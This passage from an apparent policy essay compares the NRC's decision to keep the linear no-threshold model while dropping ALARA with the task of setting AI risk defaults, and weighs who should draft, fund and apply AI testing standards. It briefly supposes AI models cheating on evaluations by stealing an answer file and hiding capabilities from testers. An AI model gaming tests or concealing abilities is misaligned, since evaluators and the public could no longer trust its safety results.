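On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation risk and to consider fixed dose limits instead. The order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. This criticism treats LNT as a claim about biology, but the NRC had defended it as a policy for uncertain cases. A policy can be reasonable even if the claim behind it turns out to be somewhat wrong.

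The order also criticised ALARA, a risk management rule that requires facilities to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the limit. ALARA follows from LNT, since reducing a small dose makes sense only if small doses do harm.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the linear model and drop ALARA. It found that no alternative had enough scientific support to replace the linear model. It also declined to set a dose below which radiation counts as safe, citing a 2020 analysis that concluded any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year. It proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specific protective measures apply when doses reach set levels.

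The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). He has a point, because no driver could be sure of obeying the second rule. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that dropping ALARA would remove companies' incentive to keep up the practices that protect people. He also warned, in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), that some parts of the proposal could allow higher doses below the cap. The proposal would keep the main limits, but facilities could apply for exceptions to the public limit, and some workers could exceed the annual limit if they stayed within a multi-year average.

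The NRC estimates that the changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, a small sum for the nuclear power industry. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the agency of bending to political pressure even as it confirmed the science. The second half of that complaint is the more interesting one, because the president had ordered the agency to rethink a scientific default and 14 months later the default was still in place.

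The support of four outside scientific bodies probably explains much of this, but other explanations are possible. *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a law-firm summary on Mondaq, points out that keeping LNT makes the new rule easier to defend in court, since a long agency review reached the same conclusion in 2021. According to AIP, the NRC planned to issue final rules in November 2026, but it does not seem to have done so by early December.

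Scientists inside the regulator have done less well. Under the same executive order, the NRC published a rule on 17 November that limits its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mostly to reviews required by statute. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The committee deals with reactors and did not write LNT, but an AI panel attached to an agency could lose its powers in the same way.

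Keeping a default's scientific assumption also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards based on it will stay. The NRC kept the assumption that small doses carry some risk but proposed to drop the general duty to reduce them. An AI regulator could likewise keep the rule "cannot rule it out, so treat it as reached" but cut the list of safeguards that apply once a threshold is reached. Anyone defending the scientific assumption therefore needs to watch the safeguards too.

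### Proposals to divide the work

The most specific plan for dividing the work in AI comes from the three Council on Foreign Relations writers whose criticism of voluntary access appeared in Section 7. They published it in July 2026, while the White House was considering an industry-funded regulator. They would assign three functions to separate organisations, each with its own source of funding.

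- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for them, and no dollar from an AI company could influence the process.
- **Infrastructure** is the shared software and equipment for testing. The labs would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation** means running the tests. Public-interest institutions would do this, and the writers suggest pairing RAND, which has experience with classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

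Labs would commit money and model access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. A small group with security clearances in the intelligence community would help evaluators design better tests but would not write them. This is a sensible way to use secret information about attackers without giving control to the agencies that hold it.

The plan is strong on funding but has two gaps. First, it does not identify which public official would adopt the specification, even though the specification would settle both what counts as "tested", which is largely a scientific matter, and what counts as "safe", which is largely a policy one. Second, it does not identify a source of neutral money. Congress could provide it, which would give politicians some control, or donors could, but many donors who care about AI have strong views on it. A compulsory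 levy on AI companies would be steadier, but all the money would come from the industry.

People who build testing infrastructure can also easily end up writing part of the specification by accident. A shared testing program has to score the run somehow when a model steals the answer file. If the specification doesn't cover this case, the programmer who writes the scoring code chooses the default, and industry money has paid for that choice. The specification would therefore have to include the scoring convention, and evaluators would have to check that the code follows it.

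The writers want early certificates to cover a company's processes and continuous monitoring, since a score for one model on one day soon goes out of date. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but it risks repeating the weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company's process without setting inference rules.

In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention that would look to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Neither job includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants members of parliament to have a formal role in the framework, and the campaign group Democracy Without Borders wants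 global citizens' assemblies. Ordinary people have as much standing as anyone in a lab to discuss how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, though a citizens' assembly could not sensibly score a run in which a model cheated.

The Red Book committee doubted that rearranging institutions would end such disputes. It thought the basic problem was how little scientists knew, and that many critics of the process really disliked the resulting decisions. That is a useful warning for AI, where no institutional arrangement will supply the missing evidence, though the choice of arrangement affects who decides what to do without it.

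### One default under three arrangements

Take the rule "a model not shown to be below a threshold is treated as above it". It leaves open what counts as "shown", and that can decide the case. Suppose scientists think there is a 40% chance that a new model is above the threshold. They then run a new test that passes 90% of models that are really below and, because testers do not always draw out everything a model can do, 30% of models that are really above. The model passes. The chance that it is above the threshold is now

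(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

Whether 18% is low enough depends on the cut-off. If the possible loss is twenty times the cost of the safeguards, as in Section 2's example, the cut-off is 5% and the model still counts as above. It would have to pass two more equally good tests, which would lower the figure to about 7% and then 2% if the tests fail independently. Their failures often won't be independent, because a model that hides an ability from one test may hide it from the next.

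The table shows what happens to the rule under three arrangements. The last two rows cover a new test that contradicts the result the rule gives for a model, in either direction.

| | Developer alone | Industry body | Panel drafts, government adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The company's safety staff | Experts whom the members lend or pay for | Independent scientists, who report the options and their error rates |
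| Who adopts | The chief executive and board | The body's board | An agency, after public comment |
| Who grants departures | The same executives | A committee of the body | The agency, after outside reviewers check the evidence |
| Who revises | The company, within days or weeks | The body, perhaps every quarter | The panel and then the agency, over months |
| A restricted model passes one new test | The company decides whether 18% is low enough | The committee applies a common cut-off | The model stays restricted until it meets the official cut-off |
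| A cleared model fails a new test | The company can act the same day, or wait | The body warns its members and relies on their agreement | The agency can impose a temporary rule, which the panel reviews later |

A developer working alone makes both the scientific and the policy choice, often in the same meeting. Its staff might honestly calculate 18%, and its executives might honestly think that is good enough, but the people who would bear the other side of the risk take no part in the decision. If a cleared model later failed a test, the company could respond faster than any other body that might write the defaults, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it didn't.

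An industry body might be strict with individual applicants but loose in its general rules. When one lab asks for a departure from a default, its rivals gain from refusing, although the refusal could look like an antitrust violation. When the body revises the rule for everybody, all its members save money if the cut-off rises from 5% to 20%. This is a guess based on incentives, since no such body has yet had to decide a case.

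If a panel and a government shared the work, the scientists would produce the 18% and the officials would choose the 5%, in public and before any company had a model at stake. This arrangement fits the inductive-risk argument best. It is also slow. A harmless model could stay restricted for months while reviewers worked out whether three tests were independent.

All three arrangements need a way to tell when the rule has failed. In the table at the start of this section, the strict rule restricts 39 models, of which 30 are harmless. A company could point to those 30 and say that testing had refuted the rule, but officials accepted false alarms at that rate when they chose it. Evidence against the rule would be a much higher rate of false alarms than the panel predicted, or two missed dangerous models where the panel had predicted one. No one could check this unless the rule's author had published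 the expected error rates.
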